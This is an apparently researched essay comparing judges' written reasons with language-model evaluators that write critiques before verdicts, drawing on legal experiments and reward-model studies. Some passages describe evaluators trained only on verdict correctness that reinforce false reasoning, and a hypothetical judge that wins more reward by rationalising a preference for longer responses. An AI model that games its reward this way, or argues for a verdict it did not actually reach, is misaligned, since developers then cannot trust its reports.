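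The effect of requiring reasons also seems to depend on the kind of bias. In survey experiments on three common errors, Chen and Libgober compared written reasons with cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies must carry out for major regulations. Reasons worked best against scope insensitivity, such as valuing a policy that saves 2,000 lives hardly more than one that saves 200. People who had to give reasons paid significantly more attention to the size of the costs and benefits.

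Framing effects were harder to reduce. People take more risks when a choice is described as avoiding losses than when the same choice is described as making gains, and asking for reasons had no clear effect on this by itself. Cost-benefit analysis also had relatively little effect unless people gave reasons too.

People who had to give reasons still favoured policies that the experimenters attributed to their own party, almost as much as people who didn't. Cost-benefit analysis significantly reduced this support, and Chen and Libgober found that the benefit seemed to come more from attempting the analysis than from doing it correctly. They argue that a procedure helps only when it disrupts the mental process behind a bias. Somebody who likes a policy because her party proposed it can easily write a paragraph in its favour, but listing the costs makes her consider the case against it. A party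 label is somewhat like an earlier reviewer's note shown to an AI evaluator, since both show who liked something but not how good it is.

The participants in these experiments were a nationally representative sample of citizens, and their task was a much simpler version of agency work. An official who writes a regulation has expert staff, has months to work on it, and may face a lawsuit over it. The results therefore give some idea of which biases written reasons might affect, but they don't show how much written reasons help officials.

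### What the instructions ask for

*Accountability in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Horselenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared some of the ways to require reasons. The 173 participants read about a murder case, decided whether the defendant was guilty, and explained the decision. One group had to justify the decision, and another had to explicate it, which means spelling out how they had arrived at it. A third group received an instruction based on falsification, which means looking for evidence that would prove one's own belief wrong. A control group received none of these instructions.

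Participants who had to explicate or falsify made more use of evidence that pointed to innocence, but those who had to justify their decision did not. All the groups still thought the defendant about equally likely to be guilty. Maegherman and colleagues suggest that the evidence people consider may differ from the evidence they use to explain a decision. For example, participants may have mentioned the defendant's alibi because the instruction called for such evidence, without giving it more weight than they otherwise would have.

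Instructions to look for counter-evidence have worked better elsewhere. *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) describes an experiment by the psychologist Barbara O'Brien in which some participants had to name a prime suspect after reading part of a case file. Their later reasoning was more biased than that of participants who had not named anyone. Thinking of explicit reasons why their suspect might not be guilty countered the bias, but thinking of other possible culprits did not.

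O'Brien's result offers another explanation for the experiments in Hangzhou. A judge who decides before writing has already committed to a conclusion, much like someone who has named a suspect. Writing first and a compulsory pause both delay that commitment, which may be why they had such similar effects on sentencing. The same review reports that prosecutors in another study showed a tendency to confirm guilt only after deciding to press charges.

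Delaying the announcement of a decision may not be enough, though, because a judge can form a belief earlier. Maegherman also describes a German study in which trial judges read identical proceedings after seeing different information. Of those who had first read the more incriminating material, 82% would have convicted, compared with 53% of the others. A judge could therefore write her reasons before announcing a decision and still use them to defend a conclusion she had already reached.

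Requiring written reasons can also change decisions simply because people want to avoid the writing. In *Punishment as a scarce resource*, students played judges who had to choose between prison and probation for nine offenders. The experimenters told half of the students that the prison was full and that they would have to justify every further prison sentence in writing. These students could avoid the writing by choosing probation, so a fall in prison sentences under such a rule would not necessarily mean that they had thought harder about the offenders.

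### Expecting to be held to account

Some of the effect of written reasons may come from accountability rather than the writing itself. Liu cites a 1998 experiment in which people who had to give reasons were less swayed by irrelevant emotions. The experimenters attributed this to a stronger sense of accountability.

The bribery experiment helps separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of being accountable for them, because the judges had little at stake except their pride. There were no real parties and no court of appeal. The judges did know that a researcher was watching, but if writing reduced their bias, it did so with much less accountability than a real judge faces.

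Liu also tested the effect of accountability alone. Another 57 judges took part, and 52 finished. They read about a man who had drowned while saving a boy. His insurance contract excluded deaths from dangers he had brought on himself, and the judges had to decide whether the insurer should pay anyway. Some learned that law students at Peking University would read and discuss their decisions. This made no difference to the verdicts or the sums awarded. But the students would never know which judge had written which decision, so the experiment is a poor guide to how judges behave when their names appear on their opinions.

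Stronger forms of accountability do seem to have an effect. Engel reports that in an experiment by Feess and Sarel (2018), the prospect of an appeal made decisions more accurate because people did not want to make a mistake or have others see a higher court reverse them. In a study of German legal practitioners that Maegherman describes, stressing a decision's consequences for the defendant made those working outside their specialism less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believed.

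Neither result depends on written reasons, because an appeal court can reverse a judge who gave none, and a judge can think about the defendant without writing anything down.

### Following rules and being right

Katz and Zamir ran four experiments on whether requiring reasons makes decision-makers less willing to depart from a formal legal rule in hard cases, where the rule conflicts with what seems fair in the circumstances. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit their data.

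They also tested whether having to give reasons changed the influence of precedent. In one version, an earlier court had departed from the rule in a hard case, and the next case was an easy one, where rule and fairness agreed. In another, the earlier court had followed the rule in an easy case, and the next case was hard. Katz and Zamir (2026) later studied language models and write in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* that requiring reasons had little effect on the models, in contrast to humans.

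A change in how often people follow a rule does not by itself show a change in accuracy. Someone who thinks courts should apply rules as written will see any move towards the rule as an improvement, but someone who thinks courts should do justice between the parties may see it as a loss. The same problem arises in the motorcycle case, where Chinese law favoured full compensation. A reader who would have spared the rider will not think that the judges who wrote first did better.

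Researchers can measure accuracy by inventing a case, because they then know the correct answer. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports an experiment in which 293 participants rated the guilt of a suspect who was innocent. The experimenters encouraged some participants to focus on the evidence rather than on a particular suspect, some to try to disprove their own beliefs, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the ratings more accurate, although most participants passed checks that they had taken the instructions in. The paper suggests that the instructions may have been too brief to change people's beliefs, or may have added to the mental effort and led people to rely on intuition again.

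That study tested advice about how to think, so it doesn't show whether written reasons would have helped. But the advice to look for disproof resembles the exercise that countered bias in O'Brien's experiment, and here it didn't improve accuracy. Finding out which of writing reasons, waiting or expecting an appeal makes judges right more often would require a further experiment with known answers and a separate group for each. Recruiting enough judges would be difficult. Zenker and colleagues pointed out that their sample already included a large share of the relevant judges in Sweden. Researchers who study AI evaluators can avoid this difficulty by giving one model thousands of comparisons with reference labels.

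## How a written critique becomes a score

A developer can run a language model on the same comparison a thousand times and can often see how probable each verdict was on each run. With those probabilities, the developer can say fairly exactly where a critique can change a verdict. An experimenter who gives a case to a human judge sees only one decision and cannot find out how the judge would have decided on another try.

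### From input to verdict

In the train example, the critique-first judge receives one text containing the grading instructions, the question about the 14:40 train and both responses. At each step of the critique, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and a program picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. Developers can instead have the program always pick the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives more or less the same critique on every run.

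After the critique, the model gives its verdict as a single token, say "A" or "B", whose probability it computes from the question, the responses and the critique. If the critique contains the sentence "14:40 plus 1 hour 35 minutes is 16:15", that will probably make "B" more likely. This effect isn't guaranteed, because both responses are still in the input and Response A's fuller explanation can directly raise the probability of "A".

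A program then has to turn the output into a score. The simplest method is to read the printed letter or number. A finer-grained method uses the probability the model gave that letter or number, so a "B" at 0.55 counts for less than a "B" at 0.99. Some developers instead add a reward head, a small component that converts the model's internal state after the critique into a number.

### One critique is one draw

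Let x be the input, c a critique and s a score or verdict. The probability that a critique-first evaluator returns s is

P(s | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(s | x, c)

The sum is over every critique the model could write. Each term is the probability of that critique multiplied by the probability of s given that critique.

Suppose the judge writes one of two kinds of critique of the train answers. With probability 0.6 it checks the arithmetic, and then chooses B with probability 0.95. With probability 0.4 it praises Response A for showing its working, and then chooses B with probability 0.1. The overall probability that it chooses B is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61.

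Nobody can compute the real sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible texts of just 100 tokens. An ordinary run samples one critique, and so only one term of the sum. Someone who reads the arithmetic critique followed by "B" can't tell that in four runs out of ten the same judge would have praised A's working and would usually have chosen A.

Developers can get closer to the whole sum by sampling many critiques and either averaging the verdict probabilities that follow them or taking a vote among the verdicts. In the example, a single run picks B 61% of the time, while a majority of 31 runs picks it about 90% of the time. Voting reduces random variation between runs, but it also makes a judge's usual mistake more frequent. If the judge praised A's working on 60% of runs and checked the arithmetic on 40%, the probability of picking B would be 44% on a single run and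 about 25% after a vote of 31.

In terms of the formula, the accuracy view is that summing over critiques gives the right verdict a higher probability, on average over many comparisons, than the same model gives it without a critique. A verdict-only judge computes the verdict's probability directly from the input, so that probability may differ from the sum. If the model also gives B a probability of 0.61 without a critique, then asking for critiques doesn't change its chance of being right on this comparison, however well the critiques read.

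### When both responses score 7

Many evaluators score each response separately, and the higher score wins. Suppose a judge that writes no critique assigns these probabilities to its possible scores:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

The most likely score is 7 for both responses, so a program that reads only that score records a tie, even though the judge's mean score is slightly higher for A. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that such ties are common. When OpenAI's GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9 without critiques, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. On those pairs, the response with the higher mean was the better one 72% of the time.

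If the judge first writes that Response A is "clear and helpful with minor weaknesses", writes much the same about B, and then gives each a 7 with probability close to 1, both means become 7 and the difference between them disappears. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much the spread of scores narrows when the judge writes a critique first. For GPT-4o, the average standard deviation of the score was equivalent to about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without a critique and 0.3 points with one. They link this narrowing to a loss of accuracy in many of their tests.

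They used one greedy critique for each response, though, so their figures describe the spread of scores after a single critique. The formula allows for spread both in the choice of critique and in the score that follows it. If a fifth of the judge's possible critiques of Response A lead to a 6, half to a 7 and the rest to an 8, then averaging over many critiques gives the mean of 7.1. If almost every critique leads to a 7, sampling more of them won't help.

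### Designs since 2024

Scalar reward models score responses without writing a critique. Developers usually train them with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. The scalar model in the train example gave A 1.9 and B 1.2, and a gap of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% chance that people prefer A. Training widens the gap in favour of the response people preferred. LLM judges already wrote critiques, but developers had mostly prompted them without training them to judge. In 2024 several groups set out to combine the two approaches.

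Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to check solutions to mathematics problems. The model writes a critique and then answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of the token "Yes", averaged over 32 sampled critiques. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, but the solution used $10 as the total for both. A model that scored the solution without writing anything gave it a 0.999 probability of being correct. The critique-writing model caught the error, and its average was 0.0015. On a harder algebra problem, the model found a simplification error in one critique, but the average was still 0.438, so it must have missed the error in many of the others.

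Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the scalar score but had the model write a critique of each response before a reward head scores it. They first trained the model to imitate critiques by a much larger model. Then they had it write its own critiques of the training examples and trained the reward head on those. When they trained the reward head on the much larger model's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points for the smaller of the two models they trained and 3.0 for the other. They attribute the drop to the difference between the critiques the reward head was trained on and the ones it is given in use.

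Averaging over up to 16 critiques per response raised this design's accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and only on reasoning tasks. On those tasks, the gain was reliable only for solutions one or two sentences long. For longer solutions, using more than eight critiques made the results worse.

The next design suggests why. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes principles for the task, critiques each response against them, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A program extracts the scores from the text and adds up each response's scores across many samples. Over 32 samples, the responses in the table above would have average totals of about 227 and 214, so a tie would be unlikely.

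On the DeepSeek group's benchmarks, the average result for this evaluator rose from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. The group also rebuilt Ankner and colleagues' design on the same base model, and eight samples raised its result by only 0.3. They report that the rebuilt evaluator's numerical scores hardly varied "even though the critique has changed a lot". If a score stays the same while the reasons change, it cannot depend much on any particular set of reasons, which is close to what the legal realists said about judges. However, the critiques may have differed in wording and still made the same main point, in which case the score should stay steady.

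DeepSeek's group also trained a second model to predict whether a critique had led to the right verdict, and counted only the half of the samples it rated highest. This raised the result with 32 samples to 72.8. Dropping critiques also changes what the vote estimates. The second model is a scalar reward model and gives no reasons for the critiques it rejects.

By 2025 developers had largely turned to reinforcement learning, in which the evaluator writes its own critiques during training and a program rewards some of them. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges at Meta this way on 22,000 pairs of responses without any human labels. For 17,000 pairs, they produced the worse response by having a model answer a distorted version of a real user's request. In the other 5,000, the worse response gave a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. They showed each pair in both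 orders and gave an extra reward only when the judge was right both times, because judges often favour whichever response comes first. The trained judges' critiques tend to list criteria, work out an answer to compare with the responses, and recheck whether each response is correct. Voting over 32 critiques added at most 1.5 points to the judges' accuracy.

Newer evaluators can also gather evidence before they decide. The evaluator in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses software tools and scores the two responses separately against the same rubric. The paper counts a tie as an error, whereas Wang, Zhang and Choi gave it half a point, so losing small differences in score would lower an evaluator's result more on this paper's test.

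### Rewarding a critique for its verdict

For each comparison in the training data, most of these reinforcement-trained judges write several critiques that each end in a verdict. A program gives each output a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't, without examining the critique itself.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares outputs for the same input. Suppose an evaluator writes eight critiques and six reach the right verdict, so the average reward is 0.75. The program subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 0.58 for each right critique and −1.73 for each wrong one. Training then makes every token of the six right critiques more likely and every token of the two wrong ones less likely. If one of the six claims that 14:40 plus 95 minutes is 16:05 but still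 correctly picks B, the evaluator becomes more likely to write that false sum.

The division has some odd consequences. When all eight verdicts are right, every adjusted reward is zero, so the evaluator learns nothing from the comparison. Raychev and colleagues meant to give a bonus to evaluators that were right in both orders, but the bonus multiplied the reward for every right output in a group by the same amount, so the division cancelled it.

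The method teaches evaluators to match labels. Raychev and colleagues started with a small model that agreed with their large reference model on 60.0% of story pairs. Training it to imitate its own critiques that had reached the right verdict raised agreement to 60.7%, and training it to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, a larger general model, raised agreement to 64.7%. With GRPO, agreement reached 83.2%.

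In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) combined imitation with a reward on the verdict token alone. They sampled several critiques for each comparison, discarded those that ended in the wrong verdict, and trained the evaluator to reproduce the rest. Using several critiques approximates the sum in the formula better than using one fixed critique. But the approximation covers only critiques that reached the right verdict, and in use the evaluator will also write some that reach the wrong one.

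A correct verdict is weaker evidence of a sound critique when it is easier to reach by luck. Wang and colleagues compare judging with mathematics, where bad reasoning will seldom lead to the exact number that solves an equation. When a judge chooses between two responses, bad reasoning will still lead to the better one about half the time. Developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice and true-or-false questions because they are easy to guess, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. They can't do that with comparisons, because the task is to choose between two responses.

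Suppose, for illustration, that half of an evaluator's critiques find the real difference between the responses and lead to the right verdict 95% of the time, while the other half are empty and lead to it 50% of the time. If right verdicts are rewarded, about a third of the rewarded critiques are empty. Wang and colleagues measured roughly similar rates of flawed critiques among right verdicts: 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a much smaller judge in the RM-R1 family, whose training rewards right verdicts. The difference in model size may account for most of that gap.

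The same invented numbers can also be used to defend the method. Sound critiques earn the reward 95% of the time and empty ones 50%, so over many comparisons training should still favour the sound ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument about an evaluator that marks each step of a solution as valid or invalid, then judges whether the whole solution is correct. Only the overall verdict earns a reward. The paper argues that when a right verdict depends on tracking whether each step is valid, rewarding right verdicts selects for faithful checking.

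That condition will often hold for a long proof. It may fail for two condolence letters if, say, people preferred the longer letter in 80% of the training pairs. An evaluator that always gave polite reasons for favouring the longer letter would then match people's choices 80% of the time, and would receive more reward than one that read the letters honestly but matched those choices less often.

The evaluator can also produce the labels used to score its critiques. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained evaluators without human labels. It averaged an evaluator's current verdicts on a pair of responses, counted as +1 or −1, with the labels the evaluator had produced for that pair earlier in training. In the paper's example, the current verdicts lean slightly towards the first response (−0.2) and the earlier labels lean towards the second (0.5), so the second is treated as the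 right answer and critiques that choose it earn the reward. The method also adds a small reward for critiques that resemble one another. Mistakes that the evaluator makes consistently can remain uncorrected under this procedure.

### Critiques written with the label known

Evaluators need example critiques, but most human preference datasets record only which response won, as Wang and colleagues point out. Developers can let a model judge each pair and keep the critiques that reach the right verdict. This method produces no critiques for pairs the model keeps getting wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. So some developers tell the model which response won and ask for a critique that reaches that verdict. They then remove the hint and train the evaluator on the critique as though it had come before the verdict.

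This resembles a judicial opinion drafted after the vote, especially by a clerk who has been told the result and must find reasons for it. A judge who drafts after the vote can at least change the result if they can't write a sound opinion supporting it. DeepSeek's group also tried giving the model the answer, and discarded any critique that still ended in a verdict that didn't match the label. Discarding these critiques is reasonable if the label is right, but it may remove the only sign that a label is wrong.

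When the model was given the correct answer as a hint, it sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, particularly on reasoning tasks. For example, it could state that Response B was correct without doing the calculation. Critiques written with the hint were still of some use. Leaving them out of the first stage of training lowered the average result from 68.8 to 68.0, while leaving out the critiques written without a hint instead lowered it to 67.4.

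Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that critiques selected only for reaching the right yes-or-no verdict were often poor, since guessing is right half the time. So they showed their critique writer a worked solution that reached the correct answer. A label alone would have revealed the right verdict but given no help in finding the mistake. With the worked solution, the writer still knew the right verdict, but could also compare the two solutions line by line and find where they differed.

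In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator on critiques written with the label already known, a method they call post-rationalization. On new pairs from the same collections as its training data, this evaluator did as well as the best one trained on its own critiques. On RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons, it did worse than the same model without such training.

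Mahan and colleagues suspect the training did harm because the critiques were unlike anything the evaluator would have written itself, so on unfamiliar tasks it produced critiques unlike those it had trained on. Another of their results supports this explanation. A model trained on GPT-4's critiques, selected for ending in the right verdict, scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with about 77% when trained on its own critiques. Ankner and colleagues' reward head also did worse on a larger model's critiques, even though the larger model had not been asked to defend a given verdict. So some of the harm comes from learning from another writer's reasons. Some may also come from the writer knowing the answer in advance, which could teach the evaluator to argue for verdicts instead of finding them. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to train on one model's critiques of the same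 pairs, written with the label and without it.

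## How much accuracy written reasons add

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test whether writing reasons makes language models more accurate judges. One compares the same judge's verdicts with and without a short critique written first. The other compares a model's verdicts with its thinking mode on and off. In that mode, the model writes a draft before its visible answer, and the draft is usually much longer than a critique and isn't meant for a reader. The effects on accuracy range from large gains to sizeable losses, depending mostly on the task, what else is in the prompt, and how the experimenters read the score.

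### Where the judge has something to work out

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Alibaba Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. The models had to pick the better response in each RewardBench pair and saw every pair in both orders. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), thinking raised average accuracy from 79% to 90%. The table breaks that gain down by task and compares it with other ways of helping the same model, all with thinking off.

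| Task | No help | Several verdicts combined | Reference answer in prompt | Grading rubric in prompt | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Harder chat | 60.1% | 61.7% | 70.3% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 90.0% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Thinking removed more than four fifths of the errors on mathematics and code but only a fifth of those on ordinary chat, so the small gain on chat isn't only because there were few errors to fix. Jayarao and colleagues' figures show a larger gain on mathematics and code than on harder chat at all three model sizes, although they write that harder chat consistently shows the largest gap between the two modes.

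Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Thinking made this model use 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation, depending on the task. Combining several quick verdicts tripled the computation but raised average accuracy by less than a point. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt used about eight times as much computation as the plain prompt and gained 4.5 points. On ordinary chat, however, combining quick verdicts did exactly as well as thinking, so the reasoning there may have added nothing beyond what repetition could.

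A stricter test would have the model write irrelevant text as long as its reasons before giving a verdict. None of these comparisons includes that control, which would serve roughly the same purpose as the one-minute pause for the judges in Hangzhou.

Thinking also can't make a model accurate if it is too weak for the task. With thinking, the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 52% to 70% on mathematics and code. On harder chat and on safety, it scored below 50% with or without thinking, no better than guessing.

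*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with two added benchmarks, including JudgeBench. The gains were again largest in mathematics and coding. Comparisons that depended on safety or factual knowledge gained little, and some got worse. In the individual cases Zhang and colleagues read, thinking helped when the judge had to check steps or reconcile several criteria, and was redundant when the better response was already obvious. It did harm when the judge started weighing irrelevant considerations.

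They then trained a router, a small program that decides for each comparison whether the judge should think. On comparisons like those it was trained on, the router matched and often beat the accuracy of a judge that always thought, while using about half as much compute. It could beat that judge only by skipping thinking where thinking would have led to the wrong verdict, so thinking turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones even when it improves average accuracy. Larger models, which were already more accurate without thinking, had less to gain from it. The models in both studies are small by current standards, and the best current judges may gain less.

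Oldfather predicted that writing would help human judges most where the law requires step-by-step reasoning, and the prediction holds up well for these models. But the models benefited from drafting their reasoning, so an evaluator that drafted its reasoning and showed readers only its answer, "B", would get the same benefit.

### When the prompt already contains the answer

One large study seems to contradict all this. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, gave small models a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Thirteen judges each assessed 64,824 solutions with a one-word verdict, limited to 10 tokens, and 64,824 by reasoning first, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

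On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate when they gave one-word verdicts, which added 2 to 7 points on the individual datasets where they helped. On general questions, which tested common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions, 8 of the 13 were more accurate when they reasoned first. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had the best overall result of any judge, 89.6%, using one-word verdicts. It reached 87.2% when it reasoned first.

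Including the correct answer in the prompt probably explains most of the conflict between the mathematics results. A judge given the train's correct arrival time, 16:15, can tell that Response A's 16:05 is wrong without adding 95 minutes to 14:40. Qwen3's results in the table above support this, since a reference answer alone recovered nearly half of what thinking added on mathematics and code.

The design may also have favoured quick verdicts. Laddha and colleagues told the judges giving one-word verdicts to look only at the final answer, and the reference labels were based on the final answer too. If a judge that reasoned first rejected a solution for a faulty step, but the final number was right, the rejection counted as an error. Some of what Laddha and colleagues call overthinking may therefore be stricter marking.

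The gain on general questions is harder to explain. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the accuracy of Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model rose from 71% with one-word verdicts to 95% with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues think ten tokens are too few for this kind of inference. But the judge was also given the correct answer on this test, so the hard part may have been finding the solution's final choice and matching it to the key.

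Grading instructions can also make a critique redundant. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score answers to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5, averaging five samples for each score. They then measured the correlation between its scores and people's, where 1 means the two sets rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

| In the prompt | Score only | Critique first |
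|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria and a reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Scoring criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

When the prompt included criteria, the critique made no real difference. When it included neither criteria nor a reference answer, the critique helped, but it recovered only about a quarter of what the judge lost without them. A likely reason is that a judge without criteria has to come up with its own, and it can do so in the critique. Oldfather expected written reasons to change nothing where settled law dictates the answer, and detailed criteria seem to settle the answer for GPT-4o in much the same way.

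Safety is the clearest case in which instructions improve accuracy more than reasoning does. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy on safety comparisons with a rubric but no thinking, and 88% with thinking but no rubric. The rubric specified, among other things, what a proper refusal contains and when refusing is a mistake. A developer's policy on such matters is partly a choice, which a model can't deduce by reasoning more.

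### Style, preference and how the score is read

Critiques add much less accuracy to judgments of general quality. MT-Bench is a set of conversations for which people chose between two models' responses. Wang, Zhang and Choi used the pairs on which all the human judges agreed, and tested AI judges with and without a brief explanation. Using averaged scores or preferences, GPT-4o matched the human choice on 83% to 87% of pairs. Adding the explanation changed this by between -0.5 and +1.4 percentage points, depending on whether the judge scored or ranked the responses. The average changes for Mikhailov and colleagues' twelve judges were about the same size, in both directions.

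In a smaller check, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed more with human annotators when it gave its score before its explanation.

Longer reasoning may make a judge agree less with people and more with other models. Laddha and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a sibling trained to reason at length. When the judges scored conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores correlated much better with those of two very large models (0.57, against 0.21 for Phi-4). When they scored summaries, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores agreed slightly less with people's (0.48, against 0.52 for Phi-4). This is only suggestive, because the two comparisons used different tasks as well as different reference scores, and the two models had different training. But a researcher who had used only the large models' scores as reference labels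 would have seen a big improvement from reasoning and missed the lower agreement with people.

How the output is turned into a score can matter more than the critique. In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment with full instructions, averaging five scores instead of taking one greedy score raised GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments from 0.636 to 0.664 without any critique, a much larger gain than the critique produced. Averaging doesn't always make up for leaving out the critique, though. With neither criteria nor a reference answer, a single score after a critique correlated better with human judgments (0.466) than the average of five scores without one (0.422).

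Wang, Zhang and Choi compared judges' printed scores with their mean scores across four models, five sets of comparisons and two ways of scoring. With mean scores, the judges did better without a critique in 30 of the 40 cases.

When the judges scored each RewardBench response separately, dropping the critique raised average accuracy by 6.5 points using means but only 1.4 using printed scores. For GPT-4o, whether the critique appeared to help depended on the method. It raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% using printed scores but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% using means.

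Wang, Zhang and Choi blame the loss of spread in a model's judgments after it writes a critique. They found this loss in every comparison for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The most extreme case was GPT-4o choosing between two RewardBench responses. On a scale where one response is 0 and the other is 1, the average standard deviation of its judgments fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so it was almost never uncertain after a critique.

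But the narrower spread can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. When the judges scored responses separately, writing a critique cut GPT-4o's spread by about 60% and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, while it cut Llama's spread by only about 40% and lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points. Llama may have written worse critiques and then followed them. A narrow spread also isn't bad in itself, because a judge that has found the arithmetic error in Response A should be nearly certain.

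Llama also did worse on RewardBench's mathematics and code when it wrote a critique, scoring 70% against 82% without one. Thinking helped Qwen3 most on that kind of comparison, but Qwen3 has a mode built for long drafts, while Llama wrote a brief explanation.

Longer reasoning seems to improve accuracy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at three lengths. They then measured each version's agreement with a much larger judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The version that wrote 43 tokens on average scored 80, the one that wrote 200 scored 86, and the one that wrote 982 scored 89. A critique of two or three sentences is closest in length to the 43-token reasoning. But the larger judge also reasoned at length before giving its labels, so the version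 trained on its longest reasoning had an advantage in matching them.

The main exception to Wang, Zhang and Choi's result is small models that chose directly between two responses instead of scoring them. These models were less accurate without a written critique. The most extreme case is Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained to evaluate text, whose accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% with a critique to 33.4% without one. Guessing would have given about 50%, so losing the critique's insight doesn't fully explain the drop. Prometheus was trained to write feedback before its verdicts, and choosing immediately may have been a task its training never covered.

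The same model reached 81.6% accuracy without a critique when it scored each response separately and the experimenters compared the mean scores. This was higher than its accuracy when it wrote a critique and chose between the responses directly. The 42-point drop therefore mostly reflects how badly one output format suits one model, not how much written reasons add to accuracy.

### Do reasons make verdicts more consistent?

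If a judge prefers Response A when A comes first and Response B when B comes first, at least one verdict is wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such contradictions to test 13 models without reference labels. The researchers collected 650 questions with six answers each and had every judge compare all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The answers came from models of very different ability in an easy set and from one capable model in a hard set. Feng and colleagues then repeated the test without asking for explanations.

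Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges contradicted themselves more often on the easy set. On the hard set, seven did so more often and six less often.

| Judge | Contradictory pairs with explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 42% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46% | 56% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 44% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 42% |
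| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 47% | 35% |

Feng and colleagues interpret these results to mean that weaker models need explanations to stay consistent, while some of the strongest don't. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-4o-mini, which was the second least consistent of the 13 judges when it wrote explanations and improved a good deal when it didn't.

Hidden reasoning may explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's small change on the hard set better than the model's strength does. Gemini reasons before it answers, so telling it to leave out the explanation shortens its output but doesn't stop the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons first, and it too changed little on the hard set, from 40% to 41%, though it went from 12% to 14% on the easy set. For models like these, a critique may be largely a report of reasoning already done. The strongest judges in this experiment date from 2025, and a test on newer ones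 would have to control their hidden reasoning as well as their visible explanations.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always choosing the longer response. Feng and colleagues report that, across the 13 models, the more consistent judges also made fewer errors on a benchmark with reference labels, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But that is a comparison between models, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate when it stopped giving written reasons.

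One kind of written reasoning did help. Feng and colleagues had an AI judge write its grading criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced contradictions by 16%. Having the same criteria in the prompt for every pair seems to have stopped the AI from changing its standards to suit the answers it was comparing. Schauer thought that giving reasons commits a legal judge in later cases, and the criteria worked in a similar way.

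### Legal decisions

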